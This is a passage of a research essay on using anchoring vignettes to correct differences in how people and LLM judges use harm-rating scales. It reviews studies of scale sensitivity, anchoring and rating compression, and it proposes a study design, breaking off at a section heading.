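Researchers can avoid contested vignettes by studying how people use a scale on questions unrelated to the subject. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, did this in a survey about happiness and life satisfaction. They included "calibration questions", which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some were vignettes, but others were visual. For example, people rated how dark each of three circles was on a slider from 0 to 100.

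In the survey, 3,358 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 18 calibration questions. People who gave higher numbers on these questions also tended to report higher well-being, and people who used more of the slider for the calibration questions tended to use more of it for the well-being questions. Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's scale use with a shift and a stretch, as in the formula for two vignettes.

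Some of the overlap in high answers could be real, since a cheerful person might also see a vignette character's life more favourably. But cheerfulness is less likely to explain why someone would see a circle as darker. The researchers also checked the method against facts such as height, which respondents gave both in ordinary units and on the 0 to 100 scale. The two answers matched more closely after the correction.

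On average across the calibration questions, about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was general, carrying over from one topic to another. The rest was specific to the topic. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that fully correcting life satisfaction ratings would therefore require vignettes about life satisfaction, which people may interpret differently. A mixture of neutral questions avoids much of the bias from those differences in interpretation but corrects only the general variation.

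If the same proportion applied to harm, a perfect correction for general scale use would reduce the typical difference between raters by only 37%, which is less than "three-fifths" may suggest. If raters' scale use shifts their ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, removing 60% of the variance leaves a variance of 0.4, or a standard deviation of 0.63 points.

The proportion could well be lower for harm. Someone who rates a grey circle 70 when most people say 60 probably has a habit of choosing high numbers, which may well affect their harm ratings too. But someone who thinks only a call to violence deserves "very harmful" has a threshold specific to harm, which their ratings of grey circles won't reveal. None of the reported results concern harm, so how much carries over is unknown.

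In the earlier notation, neutral questions make *b*꜀ close to zero, because nobody's politics should affect how dark a circle looks. This leaves *b*ₜ + (τ꜀ − τₜ), the real disagreement about the targets plus any difference between a rater's general thresholds and their thresholds for harm. Leniency about harm can therefore be mistaken for real disagreement when the correction uses neutral questions. Vignettes on the same subject as the targets can lead to the opposite error. If people and models differed by about the same amount after either correction, there would be better reason to think they really disagree about how harmful the targets are.

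Three other findings would affect the design of a harm study.

- Differences in scale use depended on the part of the scale. The averages of many demographic groups were close together on questions where the overall average was about 70, but moved apart where it was about 55. Calibration questions should therefore cover the same range as the target ratings.
- When people answered again after a median of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in stretch had persisted, but only about half of the variation in shift. Since the shift is what makes one rater more lenient overall, raters should answer the calibration questions in the same session as the targets.
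- With few calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals were noisy and biased. Benjamin and colleagues therefore corrected averages, variances and correlations across the whole sample. A harm study with a similar number of questions could use the same approach to compare people with models, but it should be much more cautious about correcting one person's rating of one text.

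## Whether a language model uses a severity scale consistently enough to correct

A vignette correction requires the rater to apply the same thresholds to the vignettes and the target items. With people, the main worry was that a rater might be stricter with real texts than with invented ones. With an LLM judge, it also isn't obvious what counts as the rater, because the same model can rate a text differently when the prompt, the answer scale or the earlier part of the conversation changes. A set of thresholds therefore belongs to a model in a particular setup rather than to the model alone. A new version may also need a new calibration, and Sunkavalli tests for instability between versions separately from strictness.

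People's thresholds drift too, but developers routinely replace a model's instructions and memory between one item and the next, which nobody can do to a person. The earlier algebra showed that the correction leaves an error of τᵥ − τₜ. Any difference between a model's vignette prompt and its target prompt can add to that error.

Some of the variation in a model's ratings is random. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings of each, and found that the scores changed with the random seed. Researchers can easily reduce this random error by asking the model many times and averaging, which is rarely practical with people. The average of 16 independent ratings has a quarter of the random error of a single rating, but averaging does not reduce an error that recurs in every rating.

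### The numbers on the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on three scales. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements for testing hate-speech detectors. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range. The table shows the agreement between the students' average rating and the models' average rating, measured by an intraclass correlation. This is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls if one set is uniformly higher, even when both have the same order.

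| Scale | All six benchmarks | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

Agreement was highest on the scale of 0 to 5 and, on five of the six benchmarks, lowest on the scale of 0 to 10. The ToxiGen column covers only 25 statements, so its differences are too small to show which scale suits harm ratings. The students also agreed slightly less with one another on the scale of 0 to 10, so the models may not be the only cause of the lower agreement there.

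For a correction, it matters more whether each model's own ratings were consistent. On the full ToxiGen set, the models' ratings on the three scales had an average agreement of 0.949 after conversion to a common range, but this measure depends heavily on how much the texts differ. Suppose a model's ratings, converted to a range of 0 to 1, are 0.1 higher on one scale than on another for every text. If the texts range from harmless to vicious and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.35, the agreement is 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.005), or 0.96. If the texts are all fairly similar, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or 0.67. In both cases, the same shift would move many borderline texts across a cut-off.

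A larger experiment found much less stability. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five recent models to rate the toxicity of 5,000 comments from news sites on 16 scales. The scales differed in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed only whole numbers, and whether they included negative numbers. They divided each scale into equal thirds for low, middle and high toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale moved between 29% and 40% of the comments to a different third. The figures were 13% to 15% for ratings of political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment.

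Scales with negative numbers caused the most problems. Under the prompt's instructions, a text with no toxicity should get the lowest score, but the models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" on scales centred on zero. On a scale from −2 to 2, a harmless comment rated 0 is in the middle third, and a slightly toxic one rated 1 is in the top third. On the scales that allowed any number, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third with negative numbers available and 12% to 22% without them.

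Some of the other movement is harder to attribute to the models. A five-point scale includes "slightly toxic", which falls in the lowest third. A three-point scale offers only "not", "moderately" and "extremely" toxic, so a rater whose perceptions haven't changed may have to call a slightly toxic comment "moderately toxic", which moves it to the middle third. No people rated the comments on several scales for comparison, and earlier survey research that Jo and colleagues review found that negative numbers on a scale shift people's answers too. A few comments would probably also have changed category if a model had rated them twice on the same scale.

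*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) gives more information about the size of the shifts because it includes human ratings on a matching scale. Fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. Ten models rated the same sentences using four scales and three levels of prompt detail, for a total of 120 judge designs. After conversion to the 1 to 7 scale, the designs' average ratings differed from the human average by a mean of 0.16 points. Changing only the scale could move a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. The scale with negative numbers (−3 to 3) was again mainly responsible. Without it, designs that differed only in scale were 0.07 points apart on average.

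So on ordinary scales, the overall level of a model's toxicity ratings may be fairly steady. Its ratings of single sentences were less accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel only in an average. The typical error for one sentence was above half a point in 83% of the toxicity designs.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether detailed instructions help. Jo and colleagues added a rubric with separate criteria for insults, threats, profanity and so on, but the models remained just as sensitive to the scale, and more reasoning barely helped. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the longest prompts cut the average toxicity bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points, mostly by reducing the problem with negative numbers. Those prompts probably helped because they gave scored examples and explained what each number on the scale meant, which a model that misreads 0 needs, whereas the rubric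 mainly described toxicity.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that each model tended either to overrate or to underrate, and did so for both toxicity and sentiment. Vignettes are meant to correct this kind of steady leniency or strictness. But changing only the scale reversed the direction of the toxicity bias in 53% of cases. Many of those biases were close to zero, so the reversals may have been small, but a researcher who had measured a model's leniency on one scale could easily apply the correction in the wrong direction on another. The models' ranking by agreement with people also varied across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first in four combinations and ninth out of ten in two others.

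Vignettes could correct the misreading of zero if the judge used the scale the same way for vignettes and targets. A judge that uses 0 for harmless texts and 2 for extreme ones would rate the mild vignette higher than the scale's designer expected, and the two-vignette formula would remove the shift. The formula would fail if the judge used 0 for some harmless texts and −2 for others.

### Earlier numbers in the conversation

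A judge that rates vignettes and then targets in one conversation can see its earlier ratings, which may bias the later ones. In an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, seven of eight models gave answers lower scores after seeing a low earlier score. The models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 calls. The table shows the average change in score from a prompt that didn't mention an earlier attempt, and the change in the share of texts that scored at least 4, the pass mark.

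| Judge | Change in score | Change in share passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For the two largest Llama models, the change in the share of texts they passed was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gemma's score barely moved, but it passed noticeably fewer texts because many of its ratings had been just above the pass mark.

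In some cases, the model may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before, rather than being pulled towards the earlier score, because all the earlier scores were below the pass mark. For one creative-writing task, Kapetanovic and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's probability of giving each score. The model's score averaged 5.00 with no earlier score and 4.36 with one, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary task, however, higher earlier scores did produce higher ratings.

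Telling the judge to ignore an earlier score does not reliably remove that score's influence. On the summary task, GPT-4.1's rating fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. The warning worked better in a separate test closer to harm grading, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. A wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning, but did not reduce it with the warning.

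Unlike these scores, a vignette's rating belongs to another text, so the effect could be weaker in a vignette study. None of these experiments tested that. Even a small effect would change the corrected level. Suppose a judge that can use half points rates the mild vignette 2, the serious one 4 and the target, on its own, 3. The target is halfway between the vignettes, so its corrected level is 0.5. If the last number in the conversation pulls the target's rating half a point towards itself, the target gets 3.5 after the serious vignette and 2.5 after the mild one. Its corrected level is then 0.75 or 0.25, although the judge's thresholds and its view of the text have not changed.

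Rating each text in a fresh conversation avoids this, because the context contains no earlier score. But then only the prompt connects the ratings. A person who gave a vignette 4 yesterday may remember it and try to be consistent, which a model in a new conversation cannot do. If the vignette is a two-line summary and the target is a full transcript, the model may well rate them by different standards. The vignettes and targets should therefore share instructions, scale and format, which is probably more important for models than for people. Fresh conversations with identical prompts look safer on the evidence so far, because earlier scores have shifted ratings in controlled tests, while the risk of separate thresholds under identical prompts is still mostly theoretical.

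### Squeezed and stretched ratings

Several studies have found that LLM judges keep to the middle of the scale, according to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). Other judges bunch their ratings at one end. The judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* gave even the worse answer in a pair a high score, and ties were common. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the better answer higher only 50% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B did so 17% of the time.

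The stretch factor *m* in the two-vignette formula can correct for a judge who uses only part of the scale, as long as the judge uses that part in an orderly way. But the formula cannot restore distinctions the judge never recorded. If a judge rates both a rude remark and a veiled threat 3, the two ratings will still be equal after any shift and stretch. Bunched ratings also make it more likely that two vignettes will tie, which makes the formula fail.

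Compression can be hard to tell apart from poor judgement. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges' essay scores rose by between 0.14 and 0.54 points, depending on the trait, for each one-point rise in the human score. When one human rater's scores were compared with another's, the figure was between 0.44 and 0.54. A slope of 0.14 could come from a judge that distinguishes the essays well but uses a narrow range of scores, or from one that barely distinguishes them, and only the first is a matter of scale use. Correcting a slope of 0.14 would mean multiplying all score differences by about seven, including those due to random error.

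The same judges also gave the lowest score too often. The human label was at the lowest level for only one of 1,548 combinations of essay and trait, while the judges put between 30 and 376 there. A judge can therefore compress the scale overall and still overuse one end of it, and a single stretch factor can't describe that pattern. A statistical model with separate thresholds for each category, like V-Dem's, could describe it if there were enough vignettes near the bottom of the scale.

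A much lower error variance doesn't always mean that a model compressed the scale. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, a model converted written survey answers into ratings with an error variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for a method based on text similarity. The paper calls this compressed variance. But the model was also more accurate in the paper's main comparison, and a more accurate rater has smaller errors, so the lower variance is weak evidence of how much of the scale the model used.

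Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found squeezing and stretching in the same data. They had one model, gpt-oss-120b, play 1,300 invented Koreans whose age, education, region and sex matched those in a national survey. In each role, the model answered 14 questions about whether the person could do digital tasks, such as sending a file or scanning for malware, without help. This task is very different from rating harm, but Song and Hong compared the model with 6,245 real adults on a common Rasch scale, which few studies of harm have done.

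The invented people's skill levels varied less than those of the real people, with a standard deviation 62% as large for computers and 73% as large for mobile devices. But in a Rasch model fitted only to the LLM's answers, the questions differed much more in difficulty than they did for people. Malware scanning was 5.6 log-odds units harder than the average question in one of the two question sets and 8.7 units harder in the other. These gaps are three to four times the full range of question difficulty in the human data.

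Part of this stretching comes from the units. A Rasch model measures distances relative to the randomness in the answers, so less random answers produce larger distances. The language model's repeated answers as the same invented person varied only about a third as much as the human scale implied, which would have spread the questions out. Rescaling all the distances by a single factor could reverse this part of the stretching.

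When Song and Hong fixed the category steps at their human values, the malware-scanning question was still 1.8 units harder, relative to the other questions, than it was for people. Shifting all the ratings to correct that question would misalign the other six on the same scale. Sachdeva and Boudol's harm ratings had a milder version of this problem among the most severe questions.

The model also chose the lowest answer, "not at all", only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, compared with 13.7% to 21.5% for real people. Of the invented people, 25 were described in the prompt as not having used the internet in the past month. On the computer questions for these people, the model chose "not at all" 17% of the time and the next answer up 75% of the time, whereas real people in the same position chose "not at all" 78% of the time. The model's threshold for choosing the lowest answer seems high, though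 25 profiles is a small sample. A plainly harmless vignette would show whether a judge avoids the lowest harm rating in the same way.

### Phrases that change a safety verdict

A judge may also react to features of an answer that have nothing to do with its harm. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content. They then asked 11 judges whether the version with the apology or the original was safer. The correct answer was always a tie, because the rest of the text, such as a list of false claims about chemtrails, was the same in both versions.

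Nine of the judges preferred the version with the apology, by margins ranging from 39 percentage points to 97 for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R preferred the version without it by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. In a more realistic test, where the two answers came from different models, adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Panels of several judges were less affected, but the apology still changed their results. Judges that agreed more with human annotators were not reliably better at ignoring the apology.

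These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between answers instead of rating them. A very slight preference can decide a choice between near-identical texts, so a margin of 97 points doesn't show that the judge would rate one text as much less harmful than the other. On a scale of 0 to 3, the same preference might rarely change the rating.

When a superficial feature of an answer changes a judge's rating, vignettes correct for it poorly. Suppose a judge sees any answer that opens with an apology as one point less harmful than it is. If none of the vignettes contains an apology, the correction estimates the judge's thresholds properly but leaves the apologetic answers one point too low. A researcher would then read the result as a real disagreement about those answers. The judge does see less harm in them, but nobody would want to preserve that view. If all the vignettes contain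 an apology, the judge looks one point more lenient than it is. The correction then raises every rating by a point, which fixes the apologetic answers but makes all the others look too harmful.

Researchers could write pairs of vignettes that differ only in whether they include an apology. They could then measure how much the apology changes the ratings and subtract that effect from the ratings of targets that contain one. But they would have to suspect in advance that a feature affects the ratings, and write new pairs for each feature they suspected.

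### One model, several standpoints

The people on a mixed panel have politics and culture that stay much the same from one text to the next. Work on prompting language suggests that a model's standpoint may be less stable, so treating each model as the same kind of participant is too simple.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write passages supporting a position, opposing it and staying neutral on each of 14 political topics in 16 languages. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to locate the neutral passages between them. If a model's neutral passages on climate policy were close to its supporting ones in Greek but close to its opposing ones in Thai, its neutral point would shift with the language.

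The neutral points varied a good deal. Of the variation that followed a pattern, 62% involved the language and 12% involved the choice of model. One adjustment per language would remove little of this variation, because a language's overall lean accounted for only 1.0% of the total variance, while particular combinations of language and topic accounted for 6.4%. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another or swap places. Differences between passages on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the total variance, mostly because the prompts asked for different aspects and genres.

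The study measured what models write rather than how they rate harm, and a model could write differently in two languages but judge harm by the same standards in both. All 11 models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation would have affected them all. Still, the result is a reason not to calibrate a judge with English vignettes and then have it rate Arabic targets under Arabic instructions. Translating the vignettes would help only if they covered the same topics as the targets, which makes vignette equivalence harder to satisfy.

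Some researchers deliberately give models a standpoint by telling them to answer as, say, a conservative woman. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, using four small open models and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of comments, which Sachdeva and Boudol also used. The models' labels changed with the assigned identity, but their biases differed significantly from those of human annotators with the same characteristics.

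Larger models may imitate people better, but the comparison counts how often one group's labels are higher than another's, so it cannot show whether a persona changed the harm the model perceived or only its threshold for the label "hate". A model told to play a conservative might use the label less often because it has learned that conservatives do, without ranking the comments any differently. Vignettes could help to separate the two, as long as the researcher treats each persona as a separate rater, because one set of thresholds for "the model" would average over all the personas. The researcher also cannot count a persona as a member of the group it imitates.

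### Which errors a correction can remove

The table sorts the errors by what vignettes can do about them, assuming that vignette equivalence holds.

| Error in the judge's ratings | Effect of a vignette correction |
|---|---|
| The same shift or stretch for every text, in one fixed setup | Removes it |
| A shift that depends on the scale, prompt, language or persona | Removes it only in the setup where the judge rated the vignettes |
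| Random changes between runs | Does not remove it, and noisy vignette ratings add more; averaging repeated ratings helps |
| A pull from earlier ratings in the conversation | May make it worse; separate conversations avoid it |
| Different levels of harm merged into one category | Cannot restore the difference |
| A reaction to one kind of text, phrase or topic | Leaves it in, unless the vignettes vary that feature |

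How much a correction helps depends on how much of the judge's error is a consistent shift. For example, a judge might rate harm half a point too high on average on a scale of 1 to 5. Its reactions to particular texts might add errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, and random changes between runs might add 0.4. The typical error for one text is then √(0.25 + 0.36 + 0.16), or 0.88 points. Correcting the shift perfectly reduces it to 0.72, and also averaging 16 runs reduces it to 0.61. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the judge's reactions to particular texts, which neither step removes.

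Correction helps averages over many texts much more. With 200 texts, the shift would make the uncorrected average wrong by about 0.5. After correction, the remaining errors would typically move the average by only about 0.05, as long as they are unrelated to what the study compares. This condition fails if, for example, one chatbot apologises in 60% of its answers and another in 10%, and the judge rates an answer one point less harmful when it contains an apology. The judge will then favour the first chatbot by half a point on average, and rating more answers will not reduce that bias.

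## A study that would test the method on people and models together

Nobody appears to have used anchoring vignettes with a panel of people and language models that grades harm. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one web search, all in early December 2026, found no such study, though a longer search might. The closest work is by Sachdeva and Boudol, who used 70 real comments to place nine models on a human scale.

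Other recent studies have compared people's harm ratings with a model's and handled the difference in scales in simpler ways. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three people rated 150 model answers from 1 to 5, while an LLM judge had used a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers rescaled the judge's scores to run from 1 to 5. If the rescaling was linear, an 8 became 4.1, which is right only if the judge gives an 8 to answers about as harmful as those people rate a 4.

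*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) came closer to a vignette study. Five people rated 36 items for perceived harm and other qualities. The researchers then put some of these items into the judge's prompt, along with all five ratings and the reasons for them. If the judge had also rated the 36 items without seeing the human ratings, the researchers could have measured how the judge used the scale.

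*StereoTales* (2026) reports a result that a vignette study might explain. People and models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. The models used the top of the scale less than people did, yet their average ratings varied more across associations (a standard deviation of 0.76, against 0.59 for people). The models may have a high threshold for the top rating. But people also disagreed with one another more than the models did about the typical association, which would pull people's averages towards the middle. A vignette about something extremely harmful would show whether the models avoid the top rating even in that case.

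### Writing the vignettes

The rude note and the published address in the earlier examples would make a poor pair for a real study. One is mainly an insult and the other mainly a danger, so a rater who cares most about insults would see a smaller gap between them than a rater who cares most about safety. A better series would change only how easily a stranger could find and hurt the neighbour. Each vignette could begin, "A user is angry with a neighbour about noise. A chatbot suggests", and end with one of these:

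- asking the landlord to speak to the neighbour
- complaining about the neighbour by first name in the building's group chat
- posting the neighbour's full name and workplace on a public website
- posting the neighbour's home address on a public website
- posting the home address and the hours when the neighbour is alone there.

*Anchoring Vignettes* recommends concrete cases that cover a single dimension, and adds that writing them often reveals a dimension nobody had noticed. The new dimension needs its own question and vignettes.

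The survey on political freedom shows how easily respondents can end up judging vignettes on more than one dimension. Many people rated outspoken Michael as freer than Kay, the newspaper critic. Wand and colleagues suggest that some people may look at whether newspapers carry political opinions at all, and others at whether someone can talk openly.

The vignette itself should state the details that matter. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, reports that people often ignored instructions to imagine characters of their own age. Putting the age next to the character's name seemed to work better, as did a short, prominent instruction.

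Some of the vignettes should also have political versions, identical except that the neighbour is a local organiser for the Democratic or the Republican Party. Each person should see only one version of a vignette, because someone who saw two might notice and give them the same rating on principle. Models can rate every version, each in a separate conversation.

Grol-Prokopczyk used a similar design with 1,765 Americans, who rated the health of characters of their own or the opposite sex. The character's sex mostly made little difference. She points out that where it did, raters could have been applying different thresholds or seeing different levels of health. The charged harm vignettes have the same ambiguity, but they can still help the researcher decide which versions to calibrate with. If the neutral and charged versions give the same estimate of each group's leniency, the choice hardly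 matters. If the estimates differ, the researcher should calibrate with the neutral versions and report how much the charged ones would have changed the result.

### How many vignettes, and which ones

*Anchoring Vignettes* reports that the World Health Organization's surveys usually had five to seven vignettes per question and sometimes twelve, but they covered a large part of the world's population. It advises piloting more vignettes than the study needs and checking how much information each one adds. A harm study might pilot ten and keep five. The same five can correct every rating a person gives, rather than a single answer as in an ordinary survey, so adding them to 40 target texts lengthens the task by only about an eighth.

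To choose among the piloted vignettes, King and Wand use entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of values is spread. Ranking a target among *J* vignettes gives a value of *C* from 1 to 2*J* + 1. If *p*ⱼ is the share of ratings with *C* = *j*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ.

Entropy is 0 when every rating has the same *C*, which means the vignettes don't distinguish between any of the ratings. It is highest, at ln(2*J* + 1), when all the values are equally common. With one vignette, *C* can be 1, 2 or 3, and *H* is 1.10 if a third of the ratings have each value. If the vignette is so mild that 90% of the targets get a 3 and 5% get each of the other values, *H* is 0.39.

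When ties and reversals turn *C* into a range, minimum entropy is the entropy in the worst case, where as many ratings as possible share one value. Vignettes that raters often tie or reverse therefore get a low score. The table shows some of Wand and colleagues' results for 3,500 people and the vignettes on political freedom. In the vignettes, Bob writes to newspapers under a false name, and Sonny is too frightened to criticise the government even at home.

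| Vignettes | Minimum entropy | People whose *C* is a range |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, Kay, Bob, Sonny | 1.90 | 1,013 |
| Kay, Bob, Sonny | 1.85 | 532 |
| Bob, Sonny | 1.49 | 425 |
| Bob | 1.04 | 0 |
| Michael, Kay | 0.92 | 684 |

Dropping the Michael vignette loses very little information and nearly halves the number of ranges. Michael and Kay together are less informative than Bob alone, because people so often give them the same rating or rank them in the unexpected order.

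Entropy is higher when the values of *C* are more spread out, but a vignette may spread them out because raters perceive it very differently. Researchers should discard vignettes that fail the checks described below before they compare entropies. They should also calculate entropy separately for people and for each model, since five vignettes that work well for people are of little use with a model that gives three of them a rating of 4.

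*Anchoring Vignettes* recommends adding vignettes in whatever part of the scale needs the most precision, so even spacing is not always the aim. A developer who blocks texts rated 4 or higher needs the most precision around the boundary between 3 and 4.

### Before, after or among the targets

Survey researchers disagree about whether to ask people about themselves before or after they read the vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* advised asking before, because reading the vignettes could influence people's answers about themselves, and the influence would depend on which vignette came first. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested the opposite order in randomised experiments. Reading the vignettes first led people to define the answer scale more similarly, and Hopkins and King regard this as a better way of explaining the question rather than a bias.

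Later results are mixed. Paccagnella and Guidolin (2023), in *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data*, asked Italian bank customers how easy they found their bank's website. Question order changed both their satisfaction and their use of the scale. These effects ran in opposite directions and sometimes partly cancelled out. Paccagnella and Guidolin also cite a small experiment by Hoffmann with German students that did not confirm the benefit of putting vignettes first.

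In a harm study, the best order depends on the purpose. Putting the vignettes first may suit a developer who only wants comparable ratings, if it brings people's thresholds together. But a researcher who wants to know how far people and models differ in ordinary grading would then underestimate the difference. This order would also prime only the people if the models rate each text in a new conversation, without seeing the earlier vignettes.

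Research on number estimates gives another reason for care. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, describe experiments by Frederick and Mochon in which people guessed the weight of a giraffe in pounds. Their guesses were higher if they had just estimated the weight of a blue whale in pounds, but not if they had estimated it in tons. Frederick and Mochon suggest that thinking about a huge number of pounds makes 1,000 pounds sound light, so people choose a larger number for the giraffe even though it seems no heavier than before. In the terms used here, the earlier number moves people's thresholds but doesn't change their perception.

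Harris and Speekenbrink got the same result with an elephant. The average guess for the giraffe was 1,131 pounds with no earlier estimate, 1,488 after an estimate in pounds, and 1,065 after one in tons. But when people also had to say which animal was heavier, the average rose to about 1,590 whichever unit they had used. The comparison may have made people think of the giraffe as a heavier animal or led them to convert tons to pounds.

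Numbers have less room to change meaning on a labelled scale of 1 to 5 than in an open guess in pounds, so the effect on harm ratings may be small. It is still a reason not to ask raters whether a text is worse than a particular vignette, since the comparison could change how harmful the text seems. Hopkins and King also found that combining the vignettes and the self-rating in one direct comparison gave inconsistent and less informative answers.

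The simplest precaution is to mix the vignettes with the targets, unlabelled and in a different random order for each person. Any drift in someone's thresholds during the session will then affect vignettes and targets about equally. Li and colleagues randomised the order of texts for the students in their comparison of grading scales, partly to limit anchoring effects. *Anchoring Vignettes* warns against showing vignettes in order of severity, because people may simply put one in each category. A random third of the people could rate the vignettes first, to measure how much the order matters. Models should rate each text in a separate conversation, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier scores pull on later ones.

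### What the correction costs in precision

The correction adds the random error in the vignette ratings to the random error in the target rating. Write σ for the standard deviation of the error in one rating, *d* for the distance between a rater's ratings of the mild and the serious vignette, and *L* for the target's corrected level, which is 0 at the mild vignette and 1 at the serious one. An error of one point in the target's rating changes *L* by 1/*d*. The same error in the mild vignette's rating changes it by (1 − *L*)/*d* in the opposite direction, and in the serious vignette's rating by *L*/*d*, also in the opposite direction. If the three errors are independent, the variance of the corrected level is about

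σ²[1 + (1 − *L*)² + *L*²] / *d*².

With σ = 0.7, *d* = 2 and *L* = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.43. It would be 0.35 if the researcher knew exactly how the rater would rate the vignettes on average. This loss of precision is smallest for a target halfway between the vignettes. For a target as far above the serious vignette as the serious vignette is above the mild one (*L* = 2), the standard deviation doubles to 0.86. The most serious vignette should therefore be about as harmful as the worst targets.

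A rater's vignette errors affect all of that rater's targets in the same way, so rating more targets does not average these errors out. The table gives the standard deviation of a corrected level for one rater, with the same σ and *d* and an average level of 0.5.

| Times the rater rates each vignette | One target | Average of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
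| Vignette ratings known exactly | 0.35 | 0.04 |

A model can rate each vignette 25 times in separate conversations. A person would soon recognise the case and repeat the earlier number, so the rating would look more precise than it was. It is better to give people several different vignettes at about the same level. Averaging over many people also helps when comparing people and models as groups, because each person makes different errors. Repetition won't remove a model's consistent reaction to a vignette's wording, so models should also rate several paraphrases.

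The formula also shows when correction reduces error. Suppose raters differ only in a uniform shift, with a standard deviation of *D* points. A single uncorrected rating then has an error variance of *D*² + σ². Correcting it with one rating of each of two vignettes removes *D*² but adds 0.5σ² for a target halfway between the vignettes. With σ = 0.7, correction therefore helps only if *D* is above about 0.5 points. Below that, it makes individual scores less accurate, even when both assumptions hold perfectly.

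### Differences with a known cause

The hardest part of testing the method is that nobody knows how much of a natural gap between people's and models' ratings comes from how they use the scale. A study can get round this by using different instructions to create gaps in scale use. It could tell half of the people, and half of the runs of each model, that 4 means "could frighten someone", and tell the other half that 4 means "could get someone seriously injured". This should change thresholds for both vignettes and targets, so a working correction should remove the resulting gap between the two halves.

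A second experiment would change the perceived harm of the targets but not the vignettes. All the targets could be chatbot answers about a particular person, followed by a line of background. Half of the raters would read that the person has already moved house because of threats, and the others that the person has lived at the same address for six years. The vignettes would always have the second kind of line, so that they don't stand out. Raters who read about the threats should see more harm in every target, and a working correction should keep that gap.

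The table shows what should happen to the two gaps under the vignette correction and three alternatives.

| Method | Gap from the definition of 4 | Gap from the news about threats |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | Stays | Stays |
| Subtracting each rater's average rating | Disappears | Disappears |
| Rasch model with one leniency value per rater | Disappears | Disappears |
| Vignette correction | Disappears | Stays |

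Subtracting each rater's average is the simplest method, but it makes a rater who was given mild texts look lenient. The Rasch model avoids that problem. However, neither method, nor the Bridge framework of Maia Polo and colleagues, can distinguish a lenient rater from one who sees less harm in everything.

If the vignette correction produced the pattern in the last row, that would be good evidence that it can separate how people and models use the scale from how much harm they perceive. It would not prove that natural leniency works the same way as leniency that comes from instructions. If the correction removed both gaps or neither, there would be little reason to prefer it to the simpler methods.

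Researchers can test the analysis on simulated data before they recruit anyone. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares the safety of 61 model configurations in ten languages, which requires some prompts that are equally difficult in every language. To check the procedure for finding such prompts, the team simulated data in which they knew which prompts were faulty. They caution that their most realistic simulation took its faults from their earlier estimates, so it tests only whether the procedure is consistent with itself. A vignette study could likewise simulate models for which some vignettes are 0.4 milder than they are for people, and measure the resulting error in the corrected ratings.

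### Signs that the correction has failed

Three checks on the real data would help to show whether the assumptions hold.

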